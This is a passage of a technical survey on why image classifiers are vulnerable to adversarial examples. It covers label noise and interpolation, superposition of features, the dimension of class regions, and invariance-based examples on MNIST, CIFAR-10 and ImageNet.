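The difficulty is that $N$ is very large. Under L-infinity the balls are cubes, and the number of cubes needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension. For MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem needs $10^{784}$ training examples. An exact count, with five cubes of side 0.2 along each dimension, gives $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$. Both numbers are far larger than the 50,000 training images at which the effect already appears in experiments.

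Real images occupy only a thin part of the input space, so the relevant number of dimensions, $k$, might be much smaller. Paleka and Sanyal checked this against results for a DenseNet121 network on CIFAR-10. In $k$ dimensions, $N$ grows like $(1/\rho)^k$, so if the theorem explained the results, $\rho^k\eta$ should be the same wherever attacks succeed equally often with the same number of training examples. Attacks reached 80 percent error with a budget $\rho$ of 0.004 when the noise rate $\eta$ was 10 percent, and with a budget of 0.001 when it was 70 percent. Setting the two values of $\rho^k\eta$ equal gives $4^k = 7$, so $k$ would be about 1.4, which is not credible for photographs.

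The theorem is nearly as strong as it can be without further assumptions, so a better proof would not close the gap. Paleka and Sanyal show this with data spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. A classifier that is wrong only at the exact locations of the mislabelled training points fits every label, yet almost no input is vulnerable, even with $1.01^d$ training examples (about 19 trillion for $d = 3{,}072$), because points on the sphere are so far apart. This is consistent with the high-dimensional theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, which applies to errors that cover a fixed share of a sphere, because the mislabelled points cover none of its area.

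Trained networks evidently don't learn such functions. Much of the damage must therefore come from how learning algorithms fit wrong labels.

### What the learning algorithm adds

Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier fits a mislabelled point by changing its answer only at that point. Another changes its answer throughout a T-shaped region, with a thin stem that touches the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Both do equally well on ordinary test data, all of which lie on the line. But an attacker can push any input under the bar upward into it, so a single wrong label makes a stretch of the line vulnerable. With the second classifier, this vulnerability requires only on the order of $1/\eta$ training examples, enough to include a few wrong labels.

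The T is only an illustration, but a region of that shape would also explain the flips at 0.01 in Nakkiran's task. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that the number of examples needed to make networks with one hidden layer vulnerable grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the dimension.

In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) proved a result of this kind for linear regression, where the model predicts a number. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\alpha$ can change the output of a linear model with weights $\hat\theta$ by up to $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|_2$, so the model's vulnerability depends on the length of its weight vector. When there are more weights than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and Hao and Zhang studied the shortest one.

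To fit noise, this vector must have weight in many directions in which the data hardly vary. Test inputs hardly vary in these directions either, so the ordinary error can shrink to zero as the dataset grows. But an attacker can move inputs along them, and Hao and Zhang show that the adversarial error grows without limit unless the noise is very small, even though the true function stays robust. Without noise, the fitted vector is a projection of the true one and can't be longer than it, so the fitted model is robust too. This resembles the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described, with noise causing the tilt.

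Fitting wrong labels doesn't always make a model vulnerable. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible robust accuracy. Their proof needs the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of training examples. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would take more than 2.5 billion dimensions, but the images have only 3,072. The result is therefore weak evidence about image classifiers.

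### Wrong labels in digits and photographs

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the mechanism on a small problem. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one or the other, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a small network on these examples and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

The result depended on the variance of the pixel noise. At 0.1, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and its test and adversarial errors both stayed low. At 0.5, it fitted all the wrong labels, and test error rose, but adversarial error rose more. The two kinds of error separated most clearly at 0.3, where both were zero until the network began to fit the wrong labels. Adversarial error then climbed rapidly while test error stayed very low.

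Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the network's internal responses. Most adversarial examples landed next to mislabelled training examples, as expected if memorizing wrong labels causes the vulnerability. The attack produced far fewer adversarial examples after 20 iterations, when the network fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it fitted the wrong ones too.

They gave random labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images in the full MNIST dataset and in CIFAR-10. As that share grew, adversarial error rose sharply while test error grew much more slowly, both in a convolutional network on MNIST and in three architectures on CIFAR-10. Label noise may hurt ordinary accuracy more on other datasets. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

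Random labels are a harsh test, because people don't make mistakes at random. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled. The new labels were wrong for about 9 percent of CIFAR-10 images, where each label was the majority choice of three annotators, and for about 40 percent of CIFAR-100 images. On both datasets, these errors harmed robustness less than the same number of uniformly random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

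Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an attacker to exploit. They checked this with the memorization score, which measures how much more likely a network is to give an example's label if that example was in its training set. A high score means the other training images do little to help the network predict that label. Images that people had mislabelled scored above average. Uniform noise, in contrast, also mislabels points in the crowded parts of the data. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, with twice the perturbation budget and a modestly larger training set, uniform noise makes at least half as many inputs vulnerable as an adversary who picks the most harmful points to mislabel.

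### When more data make matters worse

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, worked out what fitting noise costs the best possible method. In their setting each training label is the true value plus a random error $\xi_i$, and an attacker may shift a new input by up to $r$. A model interpolates to degree $\delta$ if its predictions come within $\delta$ of every training label. For the best such model, facing the hardest true function of a given smoothness $\beta$, the squared error under attack is of the order

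$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\left(|\xi_i|-\delta\right)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples $X_i$ and $d$ the number of dimensions. Every method pays the first two terms, one for the attack and one for the limited data. The third is the price of interpolation. For each input $x$, the attacker looks through the training points within reach and moves to the one with the largest error. The subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so a model pays nothing for errors smaller than $\delta$. The whole term becomes negligible once $\delta$ exceeds a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, so a loose fit costs nothing.

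Extra data can harm a model that fits its labels exactly, an effect Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". With more training examples, the attacker can reach more noisy points, and the largest error among them tends to be larger. In one simulation, the inputs lay between −2 and 2 and the attacker could shift them by 0.1, so about 4 of 80 training points were within reach, or about 15 of 300. As the sample grew from 80 to 300, the adversarial error of one interpolating method, known to be optimal when there is no attack, rose from 1.233 to 2.246. The error of a method that doesn't interpolate fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

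Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its ordinary error rose by 14 percent, while its adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The figures at epoch 1,000 varied widely between random splits of the data. In a typical run, the adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20 and the ordinary error at epoch 30.

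Peng and Yang's conclusion that deep networks that interpolate are fundamentally incapable of robustness is too strong for image classifiers. In their theory, the error of an exact fit stops shrinking once the perturbation size $r$ reaches roughly $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. With 300 examples in one dimension, this threshold is about 0.003, which is tiny. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, it is about 0.996, nearly the full range of a pixel. Peng and Yang note that high dimensions soften the effect. Their theory also assumes that the data fill the whole input space, which photographs do not. Like Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, it doesn't explain why imperceptible changes are enough to fool image classifiers, so the explanation must involve something about how networks learn.

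### How much vulnerability noise can explain

Ordinary labelling errors probably explain only a small part of adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on the original labels already fail on almost every image at a budget of 3/255. The original labels presumably contain far fewer errors than the human-relabelled version, where 9 percent of labels are wrong, yet training on that version hardly reduced robustness any further. Uniform noise at the same rate did reduce it further, which suggests that the first few errors had not already done all the possible damage.

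Sanyal and colleagues agree that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They suspect that networks also learn poor internal representations of the data, and prove that poor representations alone can cause vulnerability in a simple setting without noise. They also report that robust accuracy improved when they trained networks on finer labels, which divide each class into subclasses.

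Early stopping can improve robustness even without label noise, so its benefit is weaker evidence for label noise as a cause than it appears. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to tell 1s from 3s on a cleaned version of MNIST, and stopping early made them more robust. They also prove a similar effect for linear regression with correct labels. When there are too few examples to determine the weights, the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly includes a component at right angles to the true weights, which an attacker can exploit. A penalty on the size of the weights prevents an exact fit and shrinks this component faster than it distorts the rest. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's finding that noiseless fits are robust, because they mean that the adversarial error stays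 bounded, and a looser fit can still lower a bounded error.

Adversarially trained networks memorize less than ordinary networks. Sanyal and colleagues searched MNIST and CIFAR-10 for training images with wrong labels and found several. Ordinary networks fitted these labels, but networks trained with PGD adversarial training or a related method, TRADES, fitted none of them. Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15 percent of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had wrong labels.

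The last figure shows which images the adversarially trained network fails to fit, but it doesn't show that the network avoids fitting wrong labels. If the experiment used all of MNIST's training images, roughly 7,000 to 8,000 labels were wrong, and the network still fitted more than four in five of them.

Adversarial training also fails to fit unusual images with correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues found that the training images misclassified only by adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had higher memorization scores than average. Test images that closely resembled them tended to be misclassified too, which partly explains why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Fitting a correctly labelled dog that looks like the cats in the training set can require the same kind of isolated region as fitting a mislabelled cat. Memorization may therefore cause more vulnerability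 than wrong labels alone. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise existing work for treating mislabelled and unusual images alike, since a model needs the unusual but valid ones to do well on similar cases.

Memorized noise also can't explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learned to classify real images from adversarial perturbations alone. If the attack had turned dogs into "cats" by moving them toward a dog mislabelled as a cat, the perturbations would have contained no information about real cats, and the new network could not have learned to recognise them.

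## Feature interference as a proposed single cause

None of the causes discussed so far accounts for every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that a single cause, superposition, may be the primary reason adversarial examples exist. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal activations, such as one that represents fur, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used the term for a function of the image.

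### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a network layer has 20 hidden units, so its activations have 20 dimensions. The layer can represent 20 features as perpendicular directions, so that switching one on doesn't affect the others. If it must represent 100 features, some of their directions have to overlap. When a network spreads 100 unit vectors as evenly as possible through 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them (their dot product) is about 0.2.

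The next layer reads feature $t$ by measuring how far the activations point in its direction $f_t$. The reading is

$$a_t + \sum_{i \neq t} a_i \langle f_t, f_i \rangle,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the others. Networks can live with this because most features are absent from most images. Suppose the network ignores any reading below 0.5. Two other features, both at full strength, contribute at most 0.4, so feature $t$ stays off.

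An attacker can change all 99 other features at once. Shifting each by 0.03, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with feature $t$, adds 99 × 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.59, to the reading of feature $t$. This switches feature $t$ on without the attacker changing it directly. The Euclidean length of the whole change is about 0.3, half of what the attacker would need to get the same reading by raising feature $t$ itself. In a deep network, the attacker can repeat this at every layer, and Gorton and Lewis argue that the errors accumulate.

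### Experiments on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues first tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), on small networks that compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

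Gorton and Lewis used a similar network, which represents 100 features with 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by varying how often the input features were active. Features that are rarely active rarely interfere, so the network can represent more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, with features active from 100 percent down to 10 percent of the time, and attacked each with an L2 budget of 10 percent of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

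They also tested the reverse direction by training networks adversarially. This made the networks less vulnerable and lowered the number of features per dimension at a given level of input sparsity. In one pair of networks they compared closely, the average interference was about twice as large in the one trained normally.

The number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain vulnerability in these results. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features leave a network less vulnerable than others.

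Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classification task in which they could check whether an attack had left the right answer unchanged. Each input contains some evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With two hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 11.1 percent for eight. Most of the drop came from crowding more classes into each dimension rather than from the larger number of classes, since a network with ten classes in five dimensions still scored 87.2 percent. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

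### Six facts that superposition might explain

Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of, and list six:

- Almost all neural networks have adversarial examples, because an attacker can reach any feature through the features that overlap with it.
- Perturbations look like noise, because they combine many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.
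- Adversarial examples transfer between networks. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data would have similar weaknesses.
- Adversarial training is difficult and lowers ordinary accuracy, because a network that gives up superposition can represent fewer features.
- Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, because each unit responds to fewer unrelated things.
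- Networks trained on relabelled adversarial examples learn to classify clean images, because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features.

Researchers knew all six facts before Gorton and Lewis wrote, so the list is weaker evidence than six successful predictions would be. Other explanations account for some of the same facts. Non-robust features, for example, also explain why a second network can learn from relabelled images.

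Superposition explains that last result less easily. If a perturbation consists of features unrelated to cats, a new network should learn little about cats from it. In the worked example, an attacker who can also change the target feature would change it more than any other, but that change would still make up only about a fifth of the perturbation's squared length. The new network would have to distinguish this one useful feature from 99 misleading ones.

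Stevinson and colleagues tested the explanation of transfer in toy networks, and the results supported it. They trained networks from different random starting weights on inputs with different patterns of correlation. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 percent transferred.

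### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned features. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with ResNet18s adversarially trained on ImageNet at several L2 budgets. The more robust the network, the lower the autoencoder's error for a given number of active entries.

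Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything other than reduced overlap between features that would lower the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But adversarial training might concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which could let the autoencoder reconstruct them more accurately even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

They also found that PGD examples activated more dictionary entries than clean images did, as expected if interference were the cause. The average in the network's last stage rose from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, even though one-step attacks also fool ordinary ImageNet networks most of the time. The increase under PGD may be large partly because PGD produces activations unlike those the autoencoder learned from, which take more entries to rebuild.

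*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can increase superposition. The paper measured superposition with sparse autoencoders, counting features according to how evenly activity was spread among them. Ten equally active features count as ten, but if one dominates, the ten count as little more than one. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

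Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features on simple two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the deep layers ended up with as many as four times more than before. That growth disappeared when the network was made a quarter as wide. They conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping features when they don't.

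This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, who used the much harder ImageNet task. But it means a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, so the amount of superposition can't be what determines vulnerability. A defender of the single-cause view could reply that the extra features might overlap in less harmful ways. Bereska and colleagues' measure counts features but doesn't record how they are arranged, so it can't rule this out.

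Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no way to vary superposition in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues did so in one layer. They trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a two-dimensional layer forces the class directions to overlap heavily, but a ten-dimensional layer does not. They attacked the models using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, and measured the average overlap between classes and how well the overlaps predicted a perturbation's side effects on classes other than the original and the target.

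| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation between overlaps and side effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps influence what the attacks do but have little effect on whether they succeed. Widening the layer removed four-fifths of the overlap, but robust accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share that survived fell from about 20 to 15 percent. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't due only to a lack of capacity, but they are also evidence against interference between classes as the main cause. Earlier layers may still have had plenty of superposition, so the experiment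 doesn't rule out interference elsewhere in the network.

### Superposition as a side effect

Adversarial training might also reduce superposition even if superposition didn't cause the vulnerability. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. Elimadi tested this on the toy network with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones that were 30 times larger. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while an ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

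The design made this result likely. By a rough calculation, the attack budget was five to seven times the largest value that a weak feature could take, so an attacker could easily overwhelm any of them. Dropping a weak feature also added very little to the network's loss, because squared errors on strong features can be 900 times larger than those on weak ones. The experiment shows that the two explanations can be compatible, with non-robust features as the cause and lower superposition as a consequence of removing them, but it doesn't show that this happens in image classifiers.

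Linear classifiers are more direct evidence against superposition as the only cause. A two-class linear classifier has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions, yet it can be highly vulnerable. The attacker again adds up many small contributions, but these come from the data or from how the classifier fits the data, not from a shortage of dimensions. The bound that Gilmer and colleagues proved for concentric spheres doesn't depend on superposition either, because it applies to any model that makes errors.

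### The size of the region a network assigns to a class

Other recent attempts at a unified account start from geometry. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) offers a common mathematical language but doesn't propose a single cause. It distinguishes whether errors lie close to the data from whether a particular attack can find them.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that adversarial examples have a single cause, which is that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class extends in far too many directions. They define this set as all images to which the network assigns the class with a probability above 90 percent. To sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust it along the gradient until the probability passes that threshold.

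They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the effective dimension is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The dimension $d$ equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if a CIFAR-10 image varies equally in all directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 for the photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

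A set that extends in nearly every direction lies close to nearly every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$. If the ellipsoid is wide enough, its expected squared distance from a random image is about $(D-d)/6$. Each direction in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For a low-dimensional ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance is about 500. It falls to about 50 in their full-dimensional example, where the ellipsoid isn't quite wide enough for the formula to hold.

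Under their hypothesis, networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional sets, and lower-dimensional sets should lie farther from a random image. They tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and both held. The dimension fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, which is still far above that of photographs. In a few classes with especially low dimensions, the samples looked like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

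The sampling method makes these results less surprising. Every sample starts as uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is fragile, a tiny change makes it confident, so the finished samples are still almost pure noise and their measured dimension must be close to 3,072. The second prediction has a similar problem, because the distance from a random image to the set is the size of the change needed to produce a chosen answer, which is already close to a definition of adversarial vulnerability.

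Dimension also determines robustness only loosely. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43 percent at a budget of 8/255, although its dimensions ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. Salvatore and colleagues note that dimension alone can't predict distance even in theory, because the size and shape of the set matter too.

They argue that non-robust features can't be the full explanation, because robust networks shrink the entire set rather than only ignoring particular features. But ignoring many features could itself shrink the set, since a network that no longer responds to faint patterns needs larger changes before it becomes confident. The bugs that Crawford and colleagues distinguish from feature-based examples also enlarge it. A high dimension may therefore be a trait that vulnerable networks share, whatever made them vulnerable. Showing that it is a cause would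 require lowering the dimension without adversarial training and finding that robustness improved. None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower it.

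## Models that change their answer too easily and models that fail to change it

The adversarial examples described so far make a model change its answer when a person would not. The opposite also happens. An attacker alters an image so that people see something else, and the model keeps its old answer. Researchers call an example sensitivity-based if the model wrongly changes its answer and invariance-based if the model wrongly keeps it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, show both on a single handwritten 3 from MNIST:

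| Image | What people see | The network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original digit | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity-based example | 3 | 5 |
| Invariance-based example | 8 | 3 |

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the two formally. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer and $O(x)$ the label people would give. The attacker starts from an image $x$ on which the two agree and looks for an $x^*$ within the budget, so that $\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$, with

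$$\text{sensitivity-based: } f(x^*) \ne f(x),\; O(x^*) = O(x)$$
$$\text{invariance-based: } f(x^*) = f(x),\; O(x^*) \ne O(x).$$

In the invariance-based case, people must still see a valid class in the changed image, so an unreadable smear doesn't count. The change must also stay within the budget. Otherwise, any digit the model misreads as an 8 would be an invariance-based example for every real 8.

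Standard robustness tests don't check $O(x^*)$. They assume that no change within the budget alters the true label, but this is false on MNIST at budgets researchers commonly use.

### Information that training lets a network discard

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied what networks ignore by building one they could run backwards. It turns an image of $d$ numbers into another list of $d$ numbers without losing any information. A few of these numbers, one per class, are the scores $z_s$ that decide the answer. The classifier does not use the rest, $z_n$. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 percent, similar to the 30.4 percent of an ordinary ResNet18.

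Jacobsen and colleagues took $z_s$ from one image and $z_n$ from another, combined them, and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first image. This worked for almost any image. An ordinary ResNet152 can't be run backwards, but a gradient search found the same failure in it.

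Any network that reduces a photograph to 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores. Surprisingly, these images include recognisable pictures of other classes.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. Their argument uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. Because the reversible network loses nothing,

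$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Cross-entropy training raises only the first term on the right. Suppose the background texture alone predicts every training label. A network can then maximize this term by basing its scores on texture. The shape of the object also predicts the label, but using it would not raise the term further, so training does not push it from $z_n$ into $z_s$. If an attacker later changes the shape and leaves the texture, the answer stays the same. In line with this, a second classifier trained only on the discarded numbers $z_n$ did better than the network's own scores.

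As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$ while training the network to prevent this. On MNIST, swapping $z_n$ between images then changed the style of a digit but not its class. In a harder test, they added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that indicated its class, and left the pixel out at test time. Trained with cross-entropy, the reversible network misclassified none of the training images but 57.09 percent of the test images. The new loss reduced the test error to 34.73 percent, so the network still depended heavily on the pixel.

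In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly altered ImageNet photographs to lower a network's loss for the correct label, until people could hardly recognise them. With pixel changes of 80 on the 0-to-255 scale, their strongest attack preserved the network's answer about 91 percent of the time. Three other networks recognised fewer than 5 percent of the heavily altered images. This invariance is therefore mostly specific to the network under attack.

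### Changing a digit without changing the network's answer

To produce invariance-based examples within a budget, Tramèr and colleagues needed small edits that change what people see. They worked on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. Their L0 attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, goes as follows:

1. Take the training images of every other class and make altered copies, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shears of up to 20 percent and size changes of up to 50 percent. These alterations leave the class of a digit alone.
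2. Find the copy that differs from the original digit in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the range from black to white, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply each combination of clusters to the original, and use a generative model to choose the result that looks most like a digit of the new class.

An 8 becomes a 3 once the strokes on its left side are gone, so the last step can drop the other differences between the two images. Dropping them halved the size of the edits on average, and successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels. The L-infinity attack is simpler. It chooses a similar digit of another class and moves every pixel toward its value in that image as far as the budget allows.

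Tramèr and colleagues made 100 examples with each attack and more by hand in an image editor. They then asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as a success if at least 70 percent of people agreed on a new label. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 percent of digits. Under L-infinity with a budget of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21 percent and the hand-made edits on 26 percent. At 0.4, these rates rose to 37 and 88 percent. People labeled unaltered digits very reliably, with everyone agreeing on 98 of 100.

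They then tested how often networks agreed with people's new labels on the successful automated edits. The table includes Binary-ABS, a defence designed for MNIST.

| Network | L0 edits | L-infinity edits, 0.3 | L-infinity edits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
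| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All the defended networks, including two not shown here, did worse than the ordinary one on all three sets. The middle column is based on only about 21 images, which is too few to rank the defences reliably.

A second experiment links the harm more directly to robustness. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks of one architecture at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network's labels for the edited digits matched people's. The harm extended beyond the training budget, but the gain in robustness did not. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6 percent robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3, yet it did worse than an ordinary network on invariance-based edits of 0.3 and 0.4.

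They also tested a network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). For 87 percent of MNIST test images, it is proven that no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 can move this network from the correct label. On the 100 automated edits at that budget, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with them 12 percent of the time. The two agreement rates equal the shares of edits that had not changed people's answers, so the network agreed with people almost only where the true label had stayed the same.

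Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate of robustness proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the surrounding ball.

### Why one radius can't suit every change

Tramèr and colleagues give a general argument for the trade-off. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that alters the true label of the image $x$. In photographs, other changes of that size or larger can leave the true label the same. For example, they replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible.

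No choice of radius rules out both errors when we train a network to give the same answer everywhere within that radius of an input $x$. If the radius is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the network may still wrongly change its answer after a larger, harmless change to the input. If the radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, we train the network to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

A better measure of distance would avoid the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, we could classify any image perfectly by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, if we had a perfect classifier, we could define the distance between two images as 0 if they have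 the same label and 1 if they don't.

A perfect classifier would have both kinds of robustness, so they are compatible in principle. But a norm ball doesn't describe how such a classifier behaves.

An overly large perturbation budget can't be the whole explanation, though. Even MNIST networks trained to resist perturbations below 0.1, which are unlikely to change the true label, were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary networks. This training seems to favour features that survive perturbation, whether or not people use them to identify a digit.

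Tramèr and colleagues call some of these features "overly robust", because they predict the label in the dataset and survive changes large enough to alter the true label. They illustrate the idea with a toy task in which the true label $z$ is 1 or −1:

- The feature $x_1$ equals $z/2$ and defines the true label, so a change of more than 0.5 can flip what a person would answer.
- The feature $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the label in the world at large. It might match $z$ 50.5 percent of the time. In a dataset from which someone has removed unusual cases, it might match 95 percent of the time.

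A classifier that uses only $x_2$ scores about 95 percent on this dataset, even against changes of 0.99. But an attacker can change the true label by flipping $x_1$, and the classifier's answer will stay the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like $x_2$, because it is fairly predictive of the digit 8 and remains so under changes of 0.4. The test set doesn't reveal the error because its digits are centred and straightened, and none of them resemble the edited ones.

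The toy task also contains many weak non-robust features, and the most accurate classifier becomes too sensitive because it uses them. Removing unusual cases from the data is therefore a single cause that makes both failures possible.

If this account is right, training on data in which the irrelevant features vary should help. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting digits before perturbing them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

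### Attacked photographs that people misread

Larger budgets cause the same problem in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 could morph one class into another. The standard budget on this dataset is 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that even this can change what people see in some images.

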